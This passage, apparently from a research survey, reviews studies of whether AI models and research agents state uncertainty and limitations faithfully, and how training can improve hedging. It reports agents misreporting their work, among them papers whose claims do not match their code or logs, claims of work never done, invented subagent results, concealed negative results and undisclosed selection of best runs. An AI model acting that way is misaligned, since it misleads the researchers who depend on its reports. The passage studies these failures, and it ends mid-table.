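Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical research, in which experts assess the available studies and state how certain each conclusion is. These reviews provide an outside standard for what the evidence supports. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Viana Diniz et al., 2026) turned them into questions and compared models' answers with the experts' conclusions.

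In the main test, the researchers blocked access to the Cochrane reviews so that the models had to work from other sources. They split each answer into small factual claims, then measured how many of those claims agreed with the review and how many of the review's conclusions the answer covered. The best system in the original test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had a combined score of 0.34 out of 1. In a later test on newer reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.31.

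These scores mostly reflect missing or unconfirmed information and don't measure smoothing directly. The reviews contradicted only about 3% to 8% of the models' claims. They did not mention many of the others, some of which may have been correct.

The researchers had told every model to describe the strengths and limitations of the evidence and to say when it was weak, but when they read individual answers, they found that the models still misstated its quality. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, designed to lower blood pressure, reduced cardiovascular risk factors and disease. The Cochrane review rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low and found the effect on major cardiovascular outcomes inconclusive.

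Models also made the opposite error and described strong evidence as weak. Such an answer might get a good SmoothScore because its conclusion would not be too strong, but it could lead a patient to dismiss a treatment that works. Asking a model for limitations can therefore produce a caveat that doesn't match the evidence.

Jung and colleagues also examined 20 logs of the models' searches and answers. Eighteen showed faults in how the model combined its evidence, and 6 showed faults in how it found or chose sources. Some models claimed that a treatment worked when the evidence was "very uncertain", even after retrieving the Cochrane review. This is strong evidence that a model can find a qualification and still omit it, although 20 logs are too few to show how often that happens.

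### When sources contradict each other

A report can also lose a limit by giving only one side of a disagreement. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, describe a measure of how often this happens. It splits a report into small claims and labels each source document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The measure also records how one-sided the conflict is:

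> contradiction ratio = contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

For example, a chatbot, asked about vaccination, said that everyone should get vaccinated. Two of its sources supported this and two described exceptions, so the claim was in conflict and its ratio was 2/4, or 0.5. If the answer had mentioned exceptions for severe allergies and pregnancy, all four sources would have supported at least part of it, which counts as support, so the ratio would have been 0.

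One study gave three models conflicting passages on 100 controversial topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in the reports were in conflict, whatever the prompt. Telling the models to "be cautious and hedge accordingly" lowered the share by at most 2 percentage points. More detailed instructions to attribute claims and point out disagreements did no better overall, and raised the share for one model from 54% to 56%.

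This seems to contradict the SmoothScore experiment, in which documents and instructions together cut smoothing by more than half. Part of the difference may come from how the two methods divide up a report. SmoothScore keeps a conclusion together with its qualifications. Liu and colleagues note that their method may split a balanced sentence, such as "one study found a benefit and another found none", into two claims that contradict each other's sources. The report would then look one-sided even though it described the disagreement fairly. They also used smaller models than Luna and Sonnet 5 and chose topics on which sources disagree, so their figure of half is not an estimate for ordinary reports.

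In another test, the researchers showed models which documents supported or contradicted their first answers to multiple-choice questions, then asked them to answer again. Accuracy was 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points higher than when the models were only told to consider the evidence. On questions where the sources conflicted, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The model had the documents from the start, so it had apparently failed to use some of the evidence at first.

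## Do papers written by AI agents disclose the limits that matter?

AI agents can now take a research project from idea to finished paper, but the limitations sections they write often leave out the problems that matter most. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a critical limitation missing in 62% of 800 runs. Other studies have found that agents' papers often misdescribe the experiments behind them, although in the newest agents outright cheating seems much rarer than careless reporting.

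An agent's limitations section is easier to check than most because the agent's code, logs and data stay on disk after it finishes. Researchers can use them to work out what went wrong and see whether the paper mentions it. The agent also produced the evidence itself, whereas an agent that leaves out caveats when summarizing other people's findings may never have opened the sources.

### Five limitations, but not the two that mattered

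In one of Fei and colleagues' cases, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 wrote a report on what keeps small and medium-sized firms from adopting new technology. The model ranked a lack of skills first among several barriers and calculated that removing it would raise adoption by 3.71 percentage points.

The agent had chosen a weight for each barrier based on its reading of the literature, rather than estimating the barrier's importance from data on firms. It had then put the weights into a logistic model, which converts a weighted total into a probability using the same formula as the probes described earlier.

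Suppose a firm's total is 0, which gives a 50% chance of adoption. Removing a barrier with a weight of 0.4 raises the chance to 60%, and removing one with a weight of 0.2 raises it to 55%. The chosen weights therefore determine how the barriers rank.

The report listed five limitations and included a robustness test. The test varied the agent's chosen weights by 40% in either direction, and skills stayed first 68% of the time. But because the test started from those weights, it could not show whether they were right.

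Fei and colleagues identify two missing limitations, either of which would void the result. One is that the ranking follows from the weights. Two sentences would have been enough to disclose it:

> This ranking follows from the weights we chose. It is not evidence about which barrier matters most to real firms.

The other criticism is that the report answered a different question from the published paper behind the task, which measured prediction error. This criticism is weaker because GLM-5.2 may not have known that it had changed the question, in which case it could not have disclosed the change. The agents saw a description of earlier research and the problem it left open, but not the paper's findings. Claude Sonnet 5, given the same task, also studied technology adoption and calculated no prediction error.

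Agents can recognise results that follow from their own assumptions. For another task, Claude Sonnet 5 simulated farmers who sold through private companies or cooperatives. It set payment reliability at 0.72 for companies and 0.9 for cooperatives, and the cooperatives did better at including farmers. In its review, the agent wrote that it had chosen these values itself and had not yet shown that real companies and cooperatives differ. Fei and colleagues still count the run as a failure, because disclosing the problem does not make the result informative.

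### How often agents omit critical limitations

Fei and colleagues' benchmark, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks based on published papers in seven fields. Thirty tasks gave the agent a score to improve, and the other 70 gave it no sign of whether it was making progress. Eight agents each attempted every task once. Each agent combined a language model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, with software that let the model run code and edit files.

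Experts read complete runs and sorted the problems they found into 45 kinds of failure. An AI judge based on Claude Opus 5 then examined all 800 runs. It could rerun the agents' code, and it had to cite evidence for each problem it reported, such as a line number or an exact value.

Experts had also labelled 50 of the runs. In those runs, about 85% of the failures the judge reported matched the experts' labels, and the judge found 81% of the failures the experts had marked. Its agreement with them was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler judge that saw only the transcript and answered in one step reached 0.53.

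The table shows how often the main judge found the failures that bear most on disclosure.

| Failure | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent identified a serious flaw but did not correct it | 82.5% |
| It exaggerated its findings and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Its conclusion did not follow from its experiments | 77.5% |
| Its code differed from the method it described | 72.1% |
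| Its final review missed a fatal flaw | 62.8% |
| It omitted a critical limitation | 62.2% |
| It acknowledged contrary evidence but ignored it in its conclusions | 60.8% |

These percentages are rough. Fei and colleagues did not report the judge's accuracy for each kind of failure, so the error in the 62.2% is unknown. They also told the judge to cover 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, which may have led it to report problems that a human reviewer would let pass. The 82.5% figure needs particular care because the experts found it harder to agree on that group of failures.

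If both figures are right, then in at least 44.7% of the runs the agent left a critical limitation out of the paper and also failed to correct a flaw it had identified. The limitation and the flaw might be different problems.

A paper can also disclose a fatal limitation where few readers will connect it with the result. One agent compared a simple statistical model with a neural network for forecasting the energy used by heating and cooling systems. It opened the abstract by claiming that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60% was typical.

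In a review section of the paper, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a comparison with a naive forecast, but it did neither and left the abstract unchanged. Someone who read only the abstract would come away with a claim that the agent had already rejected.

### Papers that do not match the work

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own research. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents attempted each problem, writing 135 papers in total, with code and logs.

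GPT-6 Astra judged every paper four times. A paper passed the integrity check only if it met every condition, such as having numbers that matched the logs and a described method that matched the code. The agents had received these conditions in advance, but 114 of the 135 papers failed, many in more than one way. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, a reported number contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68, the agent claimed to have done work it had not done.

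Only three agents passed on any problem. Of the 15 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 4, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and GPT-6 Astra on 11. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it judged its own papers. For *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Claude also found the papers by OpenAI's models the cleanest, so favouritism probably does not explain the ranking. But it passed 12 papers where the original judge had passed 6, so the overall failure rate depends considerably on the judge.

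Alfaqeeh and colleagues also examined which conditions the papers failed. The papers failed 52% of checks on whether the code matched the text, 38% of checks on whether numbers could be traced, and only 1% of checks for hard-coded results, meaning numbers typed into the program instead of calculated. Many errors were small. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data, but the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten repetitions, but the agent had run nine.

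Such errors make a scope limit false. A reader looking for the conditions under which a result holds would get the wrong number of repetitions and find no hedge suggesting that the number needs checking.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced individual numbers by hand. In 18 papers, they labelled 256 numbers, of which 211 were results. They could trace 158 of these results to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 did not appear at all. In one paper, the agent reported that its method increased the number of operations on a quantum computer by a factor of 1.57. In the agent's files, 1.57 appeared only as a time in seconds.

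Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattributed numbers are much more common than numbers with no source. But the count of 47 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because agents' files contain so many numbers. When the researchers added 7 to the last digit of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the wrong numbers also appeared somewhere in the files, so an invented number would usually look misattributed.

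Errors with a recognisable origin are better evidence. Some agents gave a standard deviation as an average error, reported the baseline's result for the new method, or presented one run's result as the average of three. These look like mistakes in copying real results, although Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not count how many of the 47 were of this kind.

### Narrow claims and reviewers without the files

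Some agents often invented material in their papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simple set-up called ResearchArena to have three agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all models from earlier in 2026. Two of the researchers compared each of the 117 papers with its code and results.

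| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper did not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the question | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Score from a reviewer that saw only the paper | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score from reviewers that also saw the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |

Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it never ran. It also planned the most experiments (13.2 per paper, compared with 5.7 for Codex), possibly more than it could finish. Codex often described its papers as pilot or feasibility studies. This scope limit was accurate, and it helps explain why Codex had few mismatches even though many of its experiments were too small.

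AI systems did all the reviewing and scored the papers from 0 to 10. When reviewers saw only the text, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as an average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers with access to the files scored all three agents' papers lower. The files may not explain the whole drop, because different systems wrote the two sets of reviews.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reviewer without the files favours "honest but narrow framings" and credits candour about negative results, which human reviewers would not count as a strength. They base this on reading the reviews, and the scores give it mixed support. Codex's papers fit the description best but scored lower than Claude Code's. In the controlled rewrites by Li and colleagues, narrower claims lowered AI reviewers' scores. It is therefore unclear whether modest framing raises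 a paper's score. Either way, a reviewer without the files cannot check whether a candid limitations section covers what went wrong.

### Two papers with plenty of caveats

The best contrary evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed both results and rejected them.

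The researchers also read the agents' code and logs and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more appealing claims but reported negative results when the evidence contradicted those claims. Five times, a subagent (a second copy of the model working on part of the task) invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had been instructed to double-check this work, caught each error before the final draft.

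Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of Lee and colleagues' problems, so the two studies seem to conflict. One reason may be that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents more checks, including repeated reviews by other AI systems. They also looked for deception, whereas Lee and colleagues' stricter check could fail a paper over a wrong number of training passes. The studies largely agree on deception, since hard-coded results were rare in both. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, so they could easily have missed a problem that affects one paper in five.

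The caveats in these papers did not make them more useful. When AI reviewers objected to the basic design, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. David Africa, who reviewed one paper, found it so "dense and heavily hedged" that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. The agent's AI reviewer criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

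The other paper still claimed too much. Its agent looked for signals inside a model that would reveal when new data differed from the training data. It tried a few, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". The agent's AI reviewer had made a similar objection to the final draft, noting that six hand-designed statistics could not establish such a general result.

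Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human reviewers considered most serious, but listed them among numerous minor ones and gave them all similar weight. A long list of caveats can therefore include the fatal problem without identifying it as fatal.

### Limitations sections by human authors

Human authors often leave out important limitations too. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) cites one finding that only 17% of articles in leading journals mention limitations in the main text, and another that 27% of biomedical papers omit them altogether. These figures imply very different rates of omission, probably because the rate depends on the field, the period and what counts as a limitation.

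Some authors list minor weaknesses and avoid deeper ones because they fear rejection. Their lists can look much like GLM-5.2's five limitations. An agent trained on such papers could learn to write limitations sections with the same gaps, even though it has no reason to fear rejection. When researchers ask models directly for a paper's limitations, the models often give general ones, such as biased data, or repeat those already stated in the paper.

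Al Azher and colleagues used a language model to extract limitations from 2,700 papers at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. The average paper contained six or seven limitations and its reviewers added 10 to 12 more, so the paper itself contained roughly a third to two-fifths of the combined list.

This does not show whether people disclose more or less than agents. Many of the reviewers' objections are debatable and would not invalidate a result, so they are not comparable with the critical limitations in AutoResearchEval. The reviewers also usually judged the papers without seeing the authors' full logs. A fair comparison would need complete records of human projects, including failed runs.

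Human papers would probably also fail fairly often if a check allowed no errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study of roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. That makes the 114 failures among 135 agent papers less surprising, but it does not excuse an agent for claiming work it never did.

### Why the important limitation is missing

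An agent may leave out an important limitation because it did not notice the problem, did not connect the problem with its conclusion, or understood the problem but did not disclose it. The logs can often help distinguish these causes.

In Lee and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5 did not notice that it had left out part of its planned experiment. It planned to test four types of model in two settings but scheduled them in only one. The program it wrote to check whether its experiments were complete compared the results with the schedule instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs finished when four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient checking in 58 of the 64 submissions they examined by hand.

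Leaving out a caveat of this kind can accurately reflect the model's confidence, because the agent may have had no doubt. In one of Fei and colleagues' cases, an agent's review praised a faulty calculation as the strongest part of the paper.

One agent, Claude Opus 4.8, clearly expressed a doubt about its result but remained just as confident in its conclusion. It reported a chemistry simulation in which one version of a model gave an energy difference of about 2.0 and a control gave exactly 0. In its review, it noted that the design of the simulation guaranteed the zero, which made the contrast partly circular. It still presented the contrast as a robust finding in its conclusion.

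Fei and colleagues point out that an agent's review of its own work is just more text. In these runs, nothing required the agent to revise its conclusion after writing a damaging review. The same weakness may explain GLM-5.2's report, in which the agent described its weights as assumptions but did not work out what that meant for its ranking.

**The agent knew of a limit but did not disclose it.** This cause is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence that the agent understood what it left out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. This does not prove that they meant to hide it, since they may have thought it was not worth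 mentioning.

No study has counted how often each cause leads to a missing limitation. In AutoResearchEval, agents missed a fatal flaw in 62.8% of runs and failed to correct a flaw they had identified in 82.5%, so not noticing and not connecting often occurred in the same run. Logs also record only what an agent wrote. None of these studies probed the models' activations or measured their confidence by repeated sampling, so an agent that wrote nothing about a flaw may still have had some internal sign of it.

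## Can models be made to hedge faithfully?

Models can learn to hedge short answers much more faithfully, and training works better than prompting. The best method so far raised the average faithfulness of two small models from 0.60 and 0.54 to above 0.8 on ten sets of questions. There is much less evidence for long texts such as research reports, where a missing caveat can do the most harm.

Most of the methods use agreement among a model's repeated answers as their signal, but they differ in how deeply they change the model.

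### Asking the model to reflect

The *MetaFaith* method changes only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Liu and colleagues wrote a master prompt to have a strong model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write these instructions. Some versions have the model write down thoughts about its confidence before answering. Others describe it as an agent with high "metacognitive sensitivity", or keen awareness of its own uncertainty. The most successful version combined that description with examples of hedges.

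The prompt gives the model no measurement of its confidence, so the method depends on whatever estimate the model can already use. It still improved faithfulness by up to 61%, while accuracy stayed about the same. In 83% of comparisons, human judges preferred its answers to those from a simple request to hedge. None of 12 other prompting strategies, including personas and step-by-step instructions, raised any model's average by more than 0.08.

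Much of the gain came from telling models how to hedge. The table shows faithfulness scores (cMFG) on PopQA. The ranges cover scores for prompts written by two different models.

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging instructions only | Full *MetaFaith* prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
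| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Instructions to hedge that didn't mention self-awareness produced roughly half to three-quarters of the improvement. No score exceeds 0.75, and a model could score 0.75 by expressing even odds about every answer. The results therefore don't show how much better the models became at choosing which answers to hedge.

### Rewriting the answer afterwards

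In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and have a second model rewrite its answers. Their best estimate of how sure each answer should sound comes from asking the question 20 times and grouping the answers by meaning. If 14 of the 20 agree, the raw confidence is 0.7.

They then correct this figure using questions with known answers:

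> corrected log-odds = w × original log-odds + b

The method corrects a confidence p by multiplying its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by w and adding b. The researchers fit w and b on 30% of a dataset and test the method on the rest. If w is 1 and b is −0.85, a confidence of 0.7 becomes about 0.5. A program then searches a list of hedges for five phrases that readers take to mean roughly 0.5, and gpt-oss-20b uses them to rewrite the answer. This search matched the wording to the corrected confidence more closely than letting the rewriting model choose its own hedges.

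Readers disagree about what a phrase means, so the researchers describe each phrase with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 set by two numbers, α and β. Its average is α / (α + β), and a larger α + β means that readers agree more closely. The researchers use three language models in place of readers.

The researchers score the rewritten answers with a measure they call Faithfulness Divergence. It estimates how much readers would have to revise their impression after learning whether an answer was right. A right answer adds 1 to α, and a wrong one adds 1 to β:

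> Faithfulness Divergence = (α + β) × KL(revised distribution ‖ original distribution)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the revised distribution has moved from the original. Lower scores are better. An answer that sounds 80% certain, with α = 8 and β = 2, scores 0.12 if it is right and 1.80 if it is wrong. An answer that sounds 50% certain, with α = β = 5, scores 0.48 either way.

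Despite its name, the measure compares wording with correctness, so it assesses calibration rather than faithfulness to the model's own confidence. It can also give better scores to wording that is too cautious. If 90% of a model's answers are right, wording that conveys 0.9 (α = 9, β = 1) averages 0.42, while wording that conveys 0.8 (α = 8, β = 2) averages 0.29 (lower is better).

Across five open models, rewriting based on repeated answers reduced Faithfulness Divergence by an average of 22% on MMLU's exam questions and 66% on two other datasets. Calibration error also fell, by 45% to 59%, so the improvement isn't just a product of the new measure. The method takes considerable work, because each answer needs 20 samples and a rewrite, and each correction needs a set of questions with known answers.

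### Training on the model's own answers

Steering can add missing hedges by altering activations while a model runs, but training changes the model itself. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, or FUT, which builds its training examples from the model's own answers:

1. The researchers sample ten answers to a question.
2. For each answer, they calculate the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
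3. They convert this share into a phrase using a table based on studies of human readers. A share of 0.4 to 0.55 becomes "possible", 0.55 to 0.7 becomes "likely", and anything above 0.9 becomes "certain".
4. A second model works the phrase into the answer.
5. They fine-tune the original model on all the hedged answers.

Suppose six of ten answers name Alex van Warmerdam as the writer of *The Dress* and four name Harold Pinter. Each van Warmerdam answer agrees with five of the other nine, a share of 0.56, so it gets the hedge "likely". Each Pinter answer agrees with three of the other nine, or 0.33, so it gets "somewhat doubtful". All ten answers go into the training data, so the model should learn to name each writer about as often as before but with a different hedge.

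The researchers trained three models on 5,654 PopQA questions and tested them on other PopQA questions. OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.78 for faithfulness after training, compared with 0.58 when the researchers only asked it to hedge. OLMo2 7B reached 0.79 and Tulu 3 8B reached 0.71. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. The 13B model's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the question set.

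The wording could still be strange. An answer that contradicts all the others gets a share of 0, which the table converts to "impossible". On the test questions, 34% of the 13B model's answers were worded as "impossible" and another 20% as "almost impossible". In one example, the model was asked who directed a film and answered that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell had. This gets a good faithfulness score, but disagreement among the model's answers doesn't rule him out, and the user still doesn't know who directed the film. "I don't know, but one possibility is Roger Michell" would be more useful.

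The trained model also hedged too much when its confidence was high. "Very likely" appeared in 7.5% of all its answers but in 27% of those that became less faithful after training.

### Rewarding accurate self-judgement

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues combined repeated answers with reinforcement learning in a method they call reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback. The model learns to put a confidence from 0 to 1 after each sentence, and a second model later turns the numbers into hedges. Each round of training works as follows:

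1. The model writes 32 responses to a question, with a confidence for every sentence.
2. A judge estimates the model's actual confidence in each sentence by checking it against the model's other responses.
3. Each response earns a reward for faithfulness, averaged over its sentences: 1 − (stated confidence − actual confidence)². It earns smaller rewards for being correct, for stating a confidence that matches its correctness, and for using the right format.
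4. The model predicts, from 0 to 1, how well its stated confidence matches its actual confidence. The program compares this prediction with the share of sentences in which the two really were within 0.1 of each other.
5. The program compares each response's rewards with the group average. If a response was more faithful than average, the program multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)².
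6. It then adjusts the model to make responses with a larger advantage more likely.

For instance, a sentence with a stated confidence of 0.8 and an actual confidence of 0.6 scores 0.96 for faithfulness. If every sentence in a response is within the 0.1 limit, the actual match is 1. A predicted match of 0.9 then gives a Z of 0.99 and a multiplier of 1.99, while a prediction of 0.3 gives a multiplier of only 1.51. The model therefore learns most from faithful responses that it correctly judged to be faithful.

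To choose training questions, the researchers also have the model rate how well its wording matches its confidence on many candidates. They keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

The table compares this method with others on ten datasets. Faithfulness here is an average over each model's actual range of confidence.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
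|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Metacognitive feedback, as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| Metacognitive feedback, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The multiplier made the largest difference for Qwen, raising its score by 63%. Larger models without this training did worse. With a *MetaFaith* prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

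The improvement over the untrained Llama model is less certain than it appears in the table, because the untrained model's ten scores are identical to those in *MetaFaith* for the best prompt on each dataset, even though the two studies used different versions of the faithfulness score. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning does not have this problem.

Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to FUT's in about 96% of comparisons, mainly because FUT repeated phrases and sentence structures. But the rewriting method needs the most computing power of those covered here. Each training run used six GPUs, and the finished system still needs a second model to rewrite its answers.

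### Flags, refusals and confidence scores

Other researchers replace hedges with explicit signals that are easier to score. In one experiment by Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, the model reasons, answers and then states a confidence p. It earns 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is q, it can expect to earn:

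> q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

The model scores highest when the confidence it states equals its real chance of being right. After training, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

In a second experiment, the model could write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. A system can respond to the marker by searching for more information before the model settles on an answer.

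Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59% after training. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but part of that gain may reflect formatting, because only 59% of responses included the required answer line before training, compared with almost all afterwards.

A model can also decline to answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tried prompting. They told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". In most cases, the models still declined less than 1% of the time.

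The researchers then trained smaller models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for an error. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being correct is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 91% when λ is 10. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 4B on hard school mathematics.

| Penalty for an error (λ) | Right | Wrong | Declined |
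|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

With a penalty of 1, the model avoided about five wrong answers for each right answer it lost. With a penalty of 10, it lost about three right answers for each wrong answer it avoided. In a test on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 led the model to decline every question.

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that writes research reports and attaches confidence scores to individual claims. One part of the agent divides the topic into sections, and another turns each section into smaller questions. A search model then alternates between thinking, searching and reading, and updates its confidence after each step. The score should reflect how well the evidence gathered so far supports a conclusion, so it is closer to evidential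 fit than to agreement among repeated answers.

Such scores are hard to check because an open-ended report has no answer key. Yuan and colleagues therefore measured the search model's calibration on separate questions. Its normalised calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. That is a small improvement, and an error of 0.34 is still large for a reader deciding which claims to check.

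### Do the gains carry over to new tasks and long texts?

Faithful hedging carries over well to similar questions. After training on PopQA, FUT's 13B model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of short factual questions. FUT helped less in the comparison on ten datasets, which also included mathematics, exam questions and the detection of false statements. The Llama model's score rose only from 0.60 to 0.66 there, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

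Metacognitive feedback gave more even results across the ten datasets, with every score at 0.80 or higher. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the reinforcement learning used only PopQA, but they had first fine-tuned the models on about 1,800 examples from all ten datasets, with the measured confidence after every sentence. The models had therefore already practised on every type of question in the test.

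Results without this preparation are a better test of transfer. Llama still scored about 0.8 on most datasets, but Qwen's average was only about 0.69, compared with 0.83 after the full training. So the method can carry over to new tasks, but how well depends on the model.

Faithful hedging is largely untested in long texts. The FUT experiments used answers that almost always contained a single claim, and Liu and colleagues limited most test responses to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Calibration instructions can reduce overstatement in research reports, but they bring conclusions closer to the sources rather than to the model's own confidence.

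None of the training signals based on repeated answers would teach a model to add a missing scope limit. For example, if a model made the same overly broad claim about magnesium every time, FUT would label the claim "certain".

### Better aim or more hedging?

Uniform hedging, where a model hedges every answer equally, can score up to 0.75 when the model's confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1. FUT's best results are slightly above that, and those for metacognitive feedback are well above it, so these models must be adjusting their wording to their confidence at least some of the time. Liu and colleagues also found that metacognitive feedback worked about equally well at every level of confidence, whereas uniform hedging would work well only near one level. They found that FUT did worse when confidence was low.

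The evidence for rewriting is more mixed. Yeh and colleagues' correction normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot make the signal better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Corrections fitted on one dataset also worked surprisingly well on others. One fitted on TruthfulQA reduced Faithfulness Divergence on MMLU by 60%, compared with 22% for one fitted on MMLU itself. The researchers explain that TruthfulQA called for a stronger correction in the same direction. This suggests that much of the improvement came from making answers sound less certain in general. Any improvement in choosing which answers to hedge would have to come from the repeated answers.

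Guo and colleagues report that their training widened the gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers rather than simply lowering every score. Readers need this kind of change, although the experiments compared stated confidence with correctness, not with agreement among the model's answers.

### Can training for correctness harm faithfulness?

Liu and colleagues reported in *MetaFaith* that methods for matching confidence to correctness can make hedging much less faithful. They added three such methods to a request to hedge and tested four models. Without the methods, the models' faithfulness scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.62. One method, which gives relevant tokens more weight when estimating uncertainty, lowered the scores to between 0.10 and 0.17. Another, a prompt that asks for facts and reflection before a confidence rating, lowered them to between 0.17 and 0.29.

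This is weak evidence about training, because none of the methods retrained a model. The token-weighting method estimates confidence without rewriting the answer, so its low scores probably come from putting confidence on a different scale. The third method, temperature scaling, adjusts how evenly a model spreads probability over possible tokens. It raised faithfulness in 8 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5.

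The experiments with metacognitive feedback include a more direct test. In a preliminary version, Liu and colleagues removed the reward for matching stated confidence to correctness, and faithfulness fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.62. The calibration reward therefore did not appear to harm faithfulness, but it had only one-twelfth the weight of the faithfulness reward, and a larger one might.

The two aims conflict most clearly when a model repeats the same error. Suppose it wrongly names Harold Pinter in all 20 answers. FUT would train it to call the answer "certain", and its developers acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent confident errors. A reward based on correctness would instead train the model to state low confidence, if something in the question or the model's activations distinguishes such errors from facts it knows. That caveat would be less faithful to the model's repeated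 answers but more useful to someone who wants to know who wrote the film.

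## How much should a caveat change a reader's trust?

A hedge is a reason to trust a claim less only if the model hedges wrong claims more often than right ones. Those two rates determine how much a hedge should lower a reader's trust, but the reader can't learn them from a single answer.

### Hedging rates on wrong and right claims

The following example uses invented numbers. A model makes 1,000 claims, of which 20% are wrong. It hedges 60% of the wrong claims and 40% of the right ones.

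| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
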